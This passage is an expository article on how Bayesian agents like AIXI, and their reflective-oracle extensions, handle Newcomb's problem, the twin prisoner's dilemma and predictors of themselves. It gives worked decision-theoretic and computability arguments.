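# How reflective-oracle agents behave when facing predictors and copies of themselves

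## Newcomb's problem, copies and the limits of a Bayesian agent's hypotheses

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, introduced by Marcus Hutter in 2000. It starts with every computable hypothesis about its world, updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule as it makes observations, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. None of these hypotheses describes a world that contains another agent as powerful as AIXI, so AIXI has no correct model of a predictor that foresees its choices or of an exact copy of itself. In 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute extended AIXI with a *reflective oracle*, a device that answers questions about programs that may call the same oracle. The extended agents can treat worlds with predictors and copies as ordinary hypotheses and learn whether they are in one.

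Philosophers have also argued since 1969 about what makes a choice rational when an agent faces a predictor or a copy of itself. Their debate predates AIXI and does not depend on it.

### Newcomb's problem

The central example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces an open box holding 1,000 dollars and a closed box holding either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. The agent may take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the closed box only if it predicted one-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

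| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Two principles that normally agree lead to different choices here. Two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing, because the second row is better by 1,000 dollars in each column. Yet one-boxers almost always leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand.

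Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the action with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the action does not cause. Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells it to choose the action with the best expected outcome, conditional on taking it. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, put the two side by side using a hidden state $s$, something the agent cannot see and its action $a$ cannot influence. In Newcomb's problem $s$ is the content of the closed box. Writing $U(s,a)$ for the expected utility of action $a$ in state $s$, the rules are

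$$\text{EDT: } \max_a \sum_s P(s\mid a)\,U(s,a) \qquad\qquad \text{CDT: } \max_a \sum_s P(s)\,U(s,a)$$

The EDT and CDT agents' calculations differ in a single term, because only the EDT agent lets the action it is considering change its beliefs about the box.

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and let utility equal dollars. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 and two-boxing is worth 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000, so the EDT agent takes one box. A CDT agent assigns some probability $q$ to the closed box being full, and $q$ is the same whatever it does. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000$q$ and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000$q$ + 1,000, so the CDT agent takes both boxes for every value of $q$. With these stakes, an EDT agent takes one box as soon as the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. Everitt and colleagues conclude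 more generally that a predictor only slightly better than chance can create a problem of this kind if enough is at stake, and they give the example of employers judging whether an employee will prove trustworthy.

The most common objection to CDT is that its followers end up poor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal theorists reply that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality, and that a one-boxer who wins a million would still have done better by taking both boxes. Some hold this view even when the predictor is certain to be right. They can also accept that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box beforehand, while denying that taking one box is rational once the predictor has filled the boxes. This treats the best act and the best policy as separate questions.

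EDT also seems to go wrong in some cases. In one that Everitt and colleagues describe, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also makes them ill. Someone hands the agent a kitten. Petting it is pleasant and cannot cause an infection, but people with the parasite are more likely to pet kittens, so petting is evidence of infection. The EDT agent therefore doesn't pet the kitten, which looks like a mistake. Philosophers are also divided on Newcomb's problem. In a 2009 survey of philosophers with 931 responses, 31.4% favoured two-boxing, 21.3% favoured one-boxing and the rest chose neither.

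### The twin prisoner's dilemma

A copy of the agent can take the predictor's place. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without communicating. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
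| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the *twin* version, the agent has proof that the other player is an exact copy of it. Allan Gibbard and William Harper observed in 1978, and David Lewis in 1979, that each twin then faces a Newcomb problem in which the other twin's move plays the role of the closed box. If a CDT agent assigns probability $q$ to the other twin cooperating, it calculates an expected payoff of $2q$ for cooperating and $3q + (1-q) = 1 + 2q$ for defecting. Defecting is better by 1 whatever $q$ is, so it defects. An EDT agent expects its copy to make the same move it does, so it expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and it cooperates.

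Under EDT, cooperating requires a stronger correlation between the two choices than one-boxing does. If the other player makes the same move as the agent with probability $r$, cooperation is worth $2r$ and defection is worth $r + 3(1-r) = 3 - 2r$, so cooperation is better only when $r$ is above three quarters. Exact copies easily exceed this threshold if they are deterministic, but may not if they randomize independently.

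Game theorists normally analyse the dilemma without asking whether the players are alike. Their standard solution concept is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. In the looser *ε-Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain more than ε by doing so. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect, because a player does better by defecting whichever move the other makes. The definition holds the other players' policies fixed while one player considers a change, just as CDT holds fixed what an action does not cause. Whether to do this is exactly what is disputed when the players are twins, so the game-theoretic result is not independent support for defection.

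### AIXI

AIXI is an agent that interacts with a world in steps, and it was not designed with predictors or copies of itself in mind. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The *history* is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of each action after each history. An *environment* $\nu$ gives the probability of each percept, given the history and the latest action.

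AIXI does not know its environment. It begins with a class of hypotheses that contains every computable environment, each of which a program can represent, and gives each one a prior probability of $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Short programs get most of the probability, a version of Occam's razor that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. After an action $a$ and a percept $e$, AIXI multiplies the weight of each environment by the probability that this environment gave to $e$, and rescales:

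$$w(\nu\mid h a e) = w(\nu\mid h)\,\frac{\nu(e\mid h,a)}{\xi(e\mid h,a)}, \qquad \xi(e\mid h,a) = \sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h)\,\nu(e\mid h,a)$$

Here $h$ is the history before the action, and $\xi$ is the *mixture*, AIXI's overall forecast. If two environments have shortest programs of 10 and 12 bits, AIXI's prior makes the first four times as probable as the second. If the first gave each of the next three percepts a probability of one half, and the second predicted all three with certainty, the odds in favor of the first shrink by a factor of eight, making the second twice as probable as the first.

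AIXI changes the weights it assigns to environments only when it receives percepts. It never treats the fact that it took an action as evidence about which environment it is in. This only partly resembles CDT, because a single environment may connect actions and percepts in any computable way, whether or not anyone would call the connection causal.

To choose an action, AIXI plans with $\xi$ as if it were the true environment. For each available action, it averages over the possible next percepts, assuming that it will choose the best action after each one, and repeats this for later steps, usually giving later rewards less weight. AIXI does not collect the most reward in every environment, but it is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026). Nobody can run AIXI, which *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*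 (2012) presents as a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm. Leike (2016) proved in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that no program can converge to AIXI's exact choices, even with unlimited time, although programs can converge to policies within any chosen ε of optimal.

AIXI is interesting for the study of predictors and copies because it has a guarantee about learning. The guarantee requires *realizability*, the condition that the true environment has positive prior probability in the agent's hypothesis class. Game theorists say that such a prior contains a *grain of truth*. The phrase comes from Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, who used the condition in 1993 to show that Bayesian players of a repeated game approach a Nash equilibrium. Under realizability, a theorem that goes back to David Blackwell and Lester Dubins (1962) ensures that, with probability one, the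 largest gap between the agent's forecast probability and the true probability of any event, over the entire future, shrinks to zero.

The agent also makes little prediction error overall when its environment is simple. Meulemans and colleagues show that the expected prediction error, summed over all time, is at most the logarithm of one over the prior probability of the true environment. With AIXI's prior, if the environment has a 100-bit program, the agent's total expected error is at most about 100 bits, however long it runs. The theorem also allows the environment to change over time, so it can contain other agents that are learning, as long as it belongs to the agent's hypothesis class.

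The guarantee applies *on-path*, to the histories the agent's own policy produces. AIXI learns to predict what follows from the actions it takes, but it may remain wrong forever about the actions it does not take, as *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) points out. This limitation is mild if the agent only has to predict its own future, but more serious if its choice depends on comparing what it does with what it might have done instead.

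### Why the class leaves out predictors of the agent

Realizability fails for AIXI in environments that contain a predictor of it, because AIXI has no hypothesis in which the environment simulates it or predicts it equally well by other means. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not suppose that the game is simulating the player.

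The reason is a diagonal argument, which is easiest to see in matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins a dollar if the faces match, the second if they differ. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, imagine both players as deterministic programs that know each other's code. If each could work out the other's move, the first would match it and the second would avoid the match, but no pair of definite moves satisfies both. Nor can they find out by running each other's code, since each would simulate the other simulating it, without end. Now suppose the first player is a Bayesian program that gives positive probability to every computable opponent and plays each round for that round's dollar alone. Somebody could then write a second program that runs the first on the history so far and shows the opposite face. This opponent is computable,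 so it is among the Bayesian's hypotheses, and the Bayesian's forecasts must become accurate after finitely many mistakes. But the opponent wins every round by construction, so the forecasts never become accurate. This contradiction shows that a player that is optimal for the class of computable opponents is not computable, and neither is an opponent that can foresee its move after every history.

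AIXI's hypothesis class is slightly larger than the set of computable environments, because it includes environments whose probabilities a program can only approach from below. Meulemans and colleagues note that the class still lacks a world containing a second AIXI, because it includes AIXI's mixture $\xi$ but not AIXI's policy. Stronger hypotheses of the usual kind fail in the same way. A *halting oracle*, which reports whether any ordinary program will eventually stop, would let a player predict every ordinary program, but not in general another player equipped with a halting oracle. Moving to a more powerful class also raises the computing power its optimal agent needs, which keeps that agent outside the class.

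Meulemans and colleagues explain that adding a missing policy by hand can make it necessary to add another, without end. If player 1's best policy is missing from player 2's hypotheses, adding it changes player 2's beliefs. That can change player 2's best policy, and the new one may be missing from player 1's hypotheses. The players need a class of hypotheses that already contains the optimal policies for players who use that class.

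Small classes of this kind exist. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, made up of policies that cooperate until some fixed step, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. A Bayesian who expects only such opponents does best with a policy of the same type. But if the class also includes tit-for-tat, a natural and very simple policy that cooperates first and then repeats the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer in the class.

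One response is to give up realizability, the assumption that the agent's hypothesis class contains the true environment. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) does this, arguing that no tractable class can be expected to contain the real world. It treats Newcomb's problem as an environment that responds to the agent's policy and not merely to its actions, and it replaces Bayesian averaging with a rule that maximises the worst case. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the Bayesian agent and repairs its hypothesis class, using a reflective oracle to make the players' predictions of one another consistent. The first response is more realistic for agents with limited computing power. The second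 is better suited to isolating the decision theory, because the agent's choices can't be blamed on a hypothesis class that omits the true environment.

### Two explanations for one choice

When ordinary AIXI faces a predictor that really has foreseen its choice, the true environment is not in its hypothesis class, so a bad choice could be due to ignorance. AIXI has to rely on other hypotheses, including two short programs that contain no predictor. In the first, the closed box is full with some fixed probability whatever the agent takes, and an agent that mostly believes this takes both boxes. In the second, the closed box is full exactly when the agent leaves the open box alone, and an agent that mostly believes this takes only the closed box.

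If AIXI takes both boxes, the reason may be its decision rule, which never counts an action as evidence about which environment it is in. Or the reason may be that AIXI lacked the right hypothesis and relied on a wrong one. An observer cannot tell which from the choice alone, and the same is true if AIXI defects against a copy of itself.

Everitt and colleagues give a reason why the first explanation is hard to dismiss. The standard model of an agent takes as input the probability of each percept given each action. In Newcomb's problem, this probability can be computed by conditioning on the action, as in EDT, or by intervening on it, as in CDT, and the model doesn't specify which is correct. Learning from experience doesn't settle the question, because experience supplies these probabilities only for the actions the agent actually takes, while one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about what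 would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

A reflective oracle lets the agent include the predictor or the copy among its hypotheses and assign positive probability to the truth. If the agent still takes both boxes, the second explanation, that it lacks the right hypothesis, no longer applies. It remains to ask whether this settles the agent's choice or whether the choice still depends on how the designer specified the consequences of each action.

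## How a reflective oracle makes predictor environments part of the hypothesis class

A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does machine $M$ output 1 with probability above $p$?" Because $M$ may call the oracle, the oracle's answers must match the behavior of programs that use them. The idea developed in posts on a research forum. Jessica Taylor (2015), in *Forum Digest*, recounts that Benja Fallenstein began with a version in formal logic, and that Paul Christiano suggested using Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer program. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, then used the oracle to define a version of AIXI whose environments can contain other agents of the same kind.

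### Queries and answers

An *oracle machine* is a program that can toss coins and put questions to an oracle. A *query* is a pair $(M,p)$, where $M$ is an oracle machine that outputs 0 or 1 and $p$ is a rational number between 0 and 1. The oracle $O$ returns 1 for "above $p$" and 0 for "below $p$", and it may choose its answer at random. Write $M^O$ for the machine $M$ running with this oracle. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein and colleagues define $O$ as *reflective* if every query satisfies two conditions:

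$$P(M^O=1)>p \;\Rightarrow\; P(O(M,p)=1)=1$$
$$P(M^O=1)<p \;\Rightarrow\; P(O(M,p)=0)=1$$

Suppose $M$ outputs 1 with probability 0.7. The oracle must answer 1 to $(M,0.6)$ and 0 to $(M,0.8)$. For $(M,0.7)$, the probability equals the threshold, so the oracle may give either answer or randomize between them.

The conditions determine which complete sets of answers, covering all queries at once, are acceptable. They don't give a method for computing such a set, and it isn't obvious that one exists.

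### The liar machine

The natural way to break such an oracle is to write a machine that asks what it is about to do and then does the opposite. Call it $L$:

$$L = 1 - O(L,\tfrac12)$$

$L$ has to contain its own source code to make oracle queries about itself. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory, shows how to write such a program.

Let $x$ be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to $(L,\frac12)$. Then $L$ outputs 1 with probability $1-x$. If $x$ is below one half, $L$ outputs 1 more than half the time, so the first condition requires $x=1$, a contradiction. If $x$ is above one half, $L$ outputs 1 less than half the time, so the second condition requires $x=0$, another contradiction. If $x=\frac12$, $L$ outputs 1 exactly half the time, so neither condition applies and the oracle may randomize. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer 1 to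 this query with probability one half, as Leike and colleagues note.

An oracle that could give only definite answers would fail here, for the same reason that no pair of definite moves works when two players of matching pennies foresee each other. The machine's threshold determines how much the oracle must randomize. If the liar machine uses a threshold of 0.7 instead of one half, the same argument requires $1-x=0.7$, so the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.3. In each case, the answer probability must put the machine exactly at its threshold, because the oracle may randomize only there.

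### Machines that may not halt

AIXI's hypotheses include programs that run forever without producing their next output. An oracle cannot report which ones they are. Fallenstein explains in the post *Multibit reflective oracles* that a machine could query the oracle about whether it will loop forever, and loop exactly when the answer is no. Fallenstein's first version of the oracle avoided this problem by answering 0 to any query about a program that did not halt under every possible oracle, but this made the prior over programs awkward to define.

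The later version covers all machines. It also lets a machine take an input $y$, such as a history, so a query becomes a triple $(M,y,p)$:

$$P(M^O(y)=1)>p \;\Rightarrow\; P(O(M,y,p)=1)=1$$
$$P(M^O(y)=0)>1-p \;\Rightarrow\; P(O(M,y,p)=0)=1$$

For a machine that always halts, these are the same conditions as before. If a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and stalls with probability 0.2, the oracle must answer 1 whenever $p$ is below 0.3 and 0 whenever $p$ is above 0.5. When $p$ is between 0.3 and 0.5, the oracle has some freedom in how it answers.

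Wyeth and colleagues require a single cutoff $q$ somewhere in that gap, with the answer 1 below it and 0 above it. If $q$ is 0.4, the oracle treats the machine as one that always halts and outputs 1 with probability 0.4, which divides the missing 0.2 of probability equally between the two outputs. Leike and colleagues use a looser definition that lets the oracle randomize anywhere in the gap, but their definition does not extend easily to machines with more than two possible outputs.

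### Why a consistent oracle exists

The existence proof by Fallenstein and colleagues describes a candidate oracle by two lists of numbers. One list gives, for every query, the probability $r(M,p)$ that the oracle answers 1. The other gives, for every machine, a provisional probability $e(M)$ that it outputs 1. (An input can be treated as part of the machine's initial state.)

A correction rule takes any such pair of lists and produces new values. The new $r(M,p)$ is 1 if $e(M)$ is above $p$ and 0 if it is below. If the two are equal, the new $r(M,p)$ can be any number from 0 to 1. The new $e(M)$ depends on the machine's first step. In the table, $N$ and $N'$ are the states the machine may be in after that step, and each state counts as a machine itself.

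| First step of $M$ | New value of $e(M)$ |
|---|---|
| Ordinary computation, leading to $N$ | $e(N)$ |
| Coin toss, leading to $N$ with probability $c$ and otherwise to $N'$ | $c\,e(N)+(1-c)\,e(N')$ |
| Oracle call on $(K,p)$, leading to $N$ on answer 1 and $N'$ on answer 0 | $r(K,p)\,e(N)+(1-r(K,p))\,e(N')$ |
| Halting with output 1 | 1 |
| Halting with output 0 | 0 |

The proof needs a *fixed point*, a pair of lists that the correction rule can leave unchanged. For the liar machine, skipping intermediate steps, the rule replaces $e$ with $1-r$. It replaces $r$ with 1 if $e>\frac12$, with 0 if $e<\frac12$, and with any value from 0 to 1 if $e=\frac12$. The only fixed point is $r=e=\frac12$.

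An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a point exists if three conditions hold. First, the set of candidates must be compact and convex, which it is because every entry lies between 0 and 1 and the average of two candidates is another candidate. Second, the corrections of each candidate must form a non-empty, closed and convex set, which they do because the rule gives each entry either a definite value or a whole interval. Third, the limit of a sequence of valid corrections must itself be a valid correction. This could fail only at the jump where $e(M)$ crosses $p$, but there the rule accepts every value between 0 and 1. The proof needs permission to randomize here, because if the rule had to choose 0 or 1 at the jump, the theorem would not apply and the liar machine would be a counterexample to its conclusion.

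Induction on the number of computation steps shows that, at a fixed point, $e(M)$ is at least the probability that $M$ outputs 1 and at most the probability that it does not output 0. This implies the two conditions, including the version for machines that may stall. The argument resembles the usual proof that games have Nash equilibria, and reflective oracles correspond to equilibria of certain games.

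### Many oracles and independent calls

The theorem guarantees at least one reflective oracle, but there are many. For example, the machine $C = O(C,\frac12)$ outputs the oracle's answer to a query about $C$ itself, so if the oracle answers 1 with probability $x$, the machine outputs 1 with probability $x$. The definition allows $x=1$, because the machine then always outputs 1 and the answer is correct. It also allows $x=0$, by the same reasoning, and $x=\frac12$, and it doesn't favor any of the three.

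The oracle is even less constrained on machines that never halt, since it can assign them any output. Wyeth and colleagues use this to show that every probability distribution over sequences of symbols is computable with *some* reflective oracle. They take a machine that produces no output, assign it the desired distribution, and extend this partial oracle to all other queries. No single oracle works for every distribution, because only countably many programs can call it.

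An agent that uses a reflective oracle is not fully specified unless its definition says which oracle it uses. Two reflective oracles can assign different output probabilities to the same program, and can lead otherwise identical agents to act differently.

Calls to the oracle are also statistically independent, even when they repeat the same query. Fallenstein and colleagues include this in the definition, so the answer probabilities describe the oracle completely. If the oracle answers 1 to a query with probability $x$, two calls on that query give the same answer with probability $x^2+(1-x)^2$. This is 0.5 for the liar machine's query, where $x$ is 0.5, 0.82 when $x$ is 0.9, and 1 when the conditions force a definite answer.

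Programs cannot use the oracle as a shared source of randomness. Two exact copies of an agent with the same history have the same probability of taking each action, but they may act differently if any of those probabilities is strictly between 0 and 1. In that case, a predictor that simulates the agent may also get a different action from the one the agent takes.

### From programs to environments

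Reflective AIXI uses one fixed reflective oracle $O$, which the agent and every environment in its hypothesis class may call. An environment is an oracle machine that reads the history and the latest action and produces a percept. A percept can be a long string of bits, but the oracle only answers questions about single bits. In *Single-bit reflective oracles are enough*, Fallenstein solved this problem by having the machine produce one bit at a time, with the earlier bits as part of its input. The oracle then supplies the probability of each bit given the earlier ones, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the percept. For example, if the three bits of a percept have conditional probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, the percept has probability 0.2.

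Some of these programs stall and don't define proper probabilities, so we *complete* them. The completed program outputs 1 with probability $q$, the cutoff at which the oracle switches from answering 1 to answering 0 for a given program and input. A binary search can find $q$. If $q$ is 0.7, the oracle answers 1 at threshold 1/2, 0 at 3/4, 1 at 5/8 and 1 at 11/16, so $q$ lies between 0.6875 and 0.75. Ten queries narrow it to an interval of width 1/1024.

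Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor turn this search into a program that halts with probability 1. It makes the first query and tosses a fair coin. On heads it outputs the oracle's answer, and on tails it continues the search with the next threshold. Since the successive answers are the binary digits of $q$, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly $q$, after two tosses on average. It queries the oracle about the original program instead of running it, because running it could start an endless chain of simulations if it contains the agent.

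Completion does not change a program that always halts. It never lowers the probability of any of the original program's outputs, and it has the same effect on a given program wherever that program occurs. The class of *oracle-computable environments* consists of all oracle machines, completed in this way. The definition does not need to exclude defective programs, because completion repairs them. The class contains every computable environment and also many that no ordinary program can compute.

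Leike and colleagues encode everything in bits and assume that the agent has two actions. Wyeth and colleagues remove these restrictions with a *typed* oracle, which assigns a cutoff to each possible symbol. The cutoffs for percepts sum to one, as do the cutoffs for actions. The oracle completes environment programs into distributions over percepts and policy programs into distributions over actions. Two separate oracles would not work, because each would have to answer questions about programs that call the other oracle.

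### The mixture

AIXI forecasts with a weighted mixture of its hypotheses, and reflective AIXI does the same with the larger class. The mixture must also be oracle-computable, because otherwise the agent would be more powerful than anything in its environments and the original problem would return.

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor compute the mixture by *rejection sampling*. Their program draws an environment according to the prior, calculates the probability that this environment would have produced the percepts so far, and accepts it with that probability. It keeps drawing until it accepts an environment, then uses that environment to generate the next percept. This reproduces Bayes' rule. In the earlier example of two environments with programs of 10 and 12 bits, the program draws the 10-bit environment four times as often as the 12-bit one, but accepts it only one time in eight, while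 it always accepts the 12-bit one. It therefore uses the 12-bit environment twice as often.

The method works if the prior weights sum to one and a program can compute them to any chosen accuracy. AIXI's weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ fail both conditions. They sum to less than one, and they can only be approximated from below, because a longer search might always find a shorter program for an environment and so raise its weight.

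The trouble comes from the division in Bayes' rule. A program that has only lower bounds of 0.1 on the numerator and 0.2 on the denominator cannot guarantee that the ratio is at least 0.5, because the denominator may be larger. Leike and colleagues replace the denominator with the mixture's own completed forecast for the earlier percepts, which the oracle can supply to any accuracy. Wyeth and colleagues write this out in full, for a mixture over policies, as a program that obtains its own source code and queries the oracle about itself. This closes a gap in the 2015 construction.

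Write $\bar\xi$ for the completed mixture. Leike and colleagues show that it satisfies

$$\bar\xi(e_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t}) \;\ge\; w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t})$$

for every environment $\nu$ in the class, where $e_{1:t}$ are the first $t$ percepts, $a_{1:t}$ the first $t$ actions, and $w(\nu)$ is the prior weight of $\nu$. Because the weights sum to less than one, $\bar\xi$ need not be an exact Bayesian average, but this inequality is what the learning guarantees require. The agent's forecasts for the actions it actually takes become accurate in every oracle-computable environment.

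Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor illustrate this with an environment designed to defeat prediction by outputting, at each step, whichever bit the reflective predictor considers less likely. A similar environment built against an ordinary universal predictor would be outside that predictor's hypothesis class. The reflective predictor's hypothesis class includes this environment, and it converges to the correct forecast that each bit is 1 with probability one half.

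Like AIXI, the reflective agent updates its hypothesis weights when it receives percepts, but not when it takes actions. The oracle adds environments to the agent's hypothesis class without changing how the agent treats its own choice.

### Why the optimal policy is oracle-computable

The program that chooses the agent's actions must be an oracle machine if it is to appear inside environments. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor stated this result, and Leike and colleagues proved it.

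Suppose the agent has two actions, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Let $V(h\alpha)$ be the expected discounted reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, of taking $\alpha$ after history $h$ and acting optimally from then on. An oracle machine can calculate this value to any accuracy by planning far enough ahead. If each reward counts for 90% as much as the one before, rewards after the first 44 steps carry less than 1% of the total weight.

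It might seem enough to calculate both values and take the better action. But if the two are exactly equal, no finite accuracy reveals it, and the calculation never ends. The proof avoids this with a single call to the oracle. It constructs a machine $D$ that outputs 1 with probability

$$P(D(h)=1)=\frac{1+V(h\alpha)-V(h\beta)}{2}$$

and asks whether this is above one half. The agent takes $\alpha$ if the answer is 1 and $\beta$ if it is 0. With values of 0.6 and 0.5, $D$ outputs 1 with probability 0.55, the oracle must answer 1, and the agent takes $\alpha$. At a tie the probability is exactly one half, the oracle may answer either way, and both actions are optimal. For more than two actions, the agent compares each new one with the best so far.

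This policy randomizes only at ties, with a probability that the oracle determines. A deterministic optimal policy also exists, but Leike and colleagues note that it is typically not oracle-computable. The agent can't in general remove the randomness with a fixed rule for ties, because an oracle machine can't always recognize a tie.

Since $\bar\xi$ belongs to the class, the argument applies to it, so the policy that is optimal under the agent's own mixture is an oracle machine with finite source code that other programs can include. Every oracle-computable environment that contains this policy, or any oracle-computable modification of it, is therefore among the agent's hypotheses and has positive prior probability. Leike and colleagues thereby solved the grain of truth problem for a class that includes every computable policy. Wyeth and colleagues later gave more complete proofs and showed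 that the class meets Kalai and Lehrer's original conditions for convergence in repeated games.

### A Newcomb predictor as a hypothesis

Let $A$ be the source code of reflective AIXI. We can write Newcomb's problem as an oracle machine that contains $A$. The machine first queries the oracle on whether $A$, given the history so far, takes one box with probability above one half. If the answer is 1, it puts the million in the closed box. It then reads the agent's latest action and pays out accordingly. Because $A$ always halts, another version of the machine could instead run $A$ and fill the box if $A$ takes one box in that run.

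The two predictors differ when the agent randomizes. If $A$ takes one box with probability 0.9, the first predictor always forecasts one-boxing and is right 90% of the time. The second samples the agent's behavior and is right 82% of the time, because its oracle calls are independent of the agent's. An oracle machine that forecasts from the history alone can compute the agent's probabilities but not the result of a random choice.

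Both versions have positive prior weight, so realizability holds in either world. The reflective oracle adds the true hypothesis about a predictor to the class, but the class also keeps the simpler hypotheses that ordinary AIXI had, including false ones. One of these is a *copying environment*, in which the agent's present action directly determines the content of the closed box. It contains no predictor and needs no copy of $A$, so its program may be shorter and its prior weight larger.

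### Limit-computability

No program can compute a reflective oracle. But some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, which means a program can produce an endless series of guesses that converge to the right value for each answer probability. Leike and colleagues compare this to an algorithm that can be stopped at any time and always has a preliminary answer. After long enough the answer is close to correct, but nobody can tell when that has happened.

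The construction uses a program that numbers all possible queries. At stage $k$, the program assigns a probability to each of the first $k$ queries, using only multiples of $2^{-k}$. It then runs the machines in those queries for at most $k$ steps and checks whether their behavior so far contradicts the assignment. At stage 10, for example, it uses ten queries, multiples of 1/1024 and at most ten steps. If the assignment passes, the program looks for a slightly finer one that extends it to the next query. If no extension passes, the program backtracks.

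The existence theorem guarantees that the search always has a sequence of assignments that passes, since rounding off a true reflective oracle gives one. Each stage has only finitely many possible assignments, so the program revises its choice at each stage finitely often, and the sequence it settles on converges to a reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues extend the construction to machines with more than two possible outputs.

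With such an oracle, reflective AIXI's action probabilities are limit-computable as well. Ordinary AIXI is not limit-computable, as Leike and Hutter showed in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), partly because of ties. When two actions have equal value, successive approximations may keep reversing their ranking forever, so a choice based on the ranking never settles. A version of AIXI that tolerates an error of ε can settle on either action. Reflective AIXI uses the oracle to break the tie, and the search converges to the probability of the oracle's answer.

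Leike and colleagues also prove that no single machine can use every reflective oracle to decide whether ordinary programs halt. If one could, it would work with the limit-computable oracle, and an oracle machine could then calculate that oracle's answers to within one third. One could then build a liar machine that calls the oracle only to settle halting questions, where its answers are definite. The liar machine would use those answers to calculate what the oracle says about the liar machine itself, then deterministically do the opposite. No reflective oracle can answer correctly about such a machine. The result does not rule out deciding halting with a particular reflective oracle. Not all reflective oracles are limit-computable, and since any distribution is computable with some reflective oracle, a specially chosen one could encode the answers to the halting problem.

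### What the construction does not provide

Reflective AIXI is limit-computable but not a practical algorithm. The search for the oracle has no known rate of convergence, and the agent plans with a mixture of all programs at once. According to a comment below *Single-bit reflective oracles are enough*, versions of the reflective predictor and agent have been written in Haskell. This shows that the definitions can be stated as code, but no computer can supply the exact oracle they need. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor acknowledge that reflective oracles don't exist in the real world, and they expect real systems that predict other predictors to remain uncertain about mathematical facts, including what a given program will output. Reflective AIXI has no such uncertainty because it can find the output probabilities of any completed program to any accuracy.

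The construction also does not model the gap in computing power that Newcomb's problem suggests, where the predictor understands the agent better than the agent understands itself. An environment may contain a predictor weaker than the agent, such as an ordinary program with a time limit, but not one that is fundamentally stronger, because every program in the class can call the same oracle. If the agent knows the predictor's program, it can work out the probability of each forecast as easily as the predictor can work out the probability of each action.

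Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle. They consider it more reasonable when a single agent uses one oracle to model both itself and its environment. More speculatively, they suggest the assumption might fit members of a common culture or the parts of one mind. The agent's learning guarantees also apply in an environment that never calls an oracle, as long as it belongs to the hypothesis class.

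## What the agent does when a predictor anticipates a single choice

Reflective AIXI learns about its environment over many steps. How it handles a predictor is easier to see in a simpler agent that makes one choice and already knows what kind of world it is in. Fallenstein and colleagues define such an agent and prove that it follows causal decision theory, given a program that describes the consequences of each action, which the designer has to supply. In Newcomb's problem, one natural version of this program makes the agent take both boxes and another makes it take only the closed box, even though the oracle, predictor and decision rule are the same.

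### An agent that makes one choice

The agent has two actions, 0 and 1. A *world program* $W$ is an oracle machine that simulates the world, including the agent, and returns the outcome. If the agent is unsure which world it is in, $W$ first samples a hypothesis according to the agent's beliefs, then simulates the corresponding world. $W$ calls the agent's program, $A$, during the simulation.

To compare its actions, the agent also needs a *counterfactual world program* $W_A(a)$, which returns what would happen if the agent took action $a$. Fallenstein and colleagues give the example of a robot in a simulated physical world. The program runs the simulation, but replaces the output of the robot's decision-making component with 0 or 1. They place one condition on it:

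$$W() = W_A(A())$$

When $a$ is the action the agent really takes, the counterfactual program must return what really happens, with the same probabilities if the outcome is random. The condition doesn't directly restrict what the program returns for other actions.

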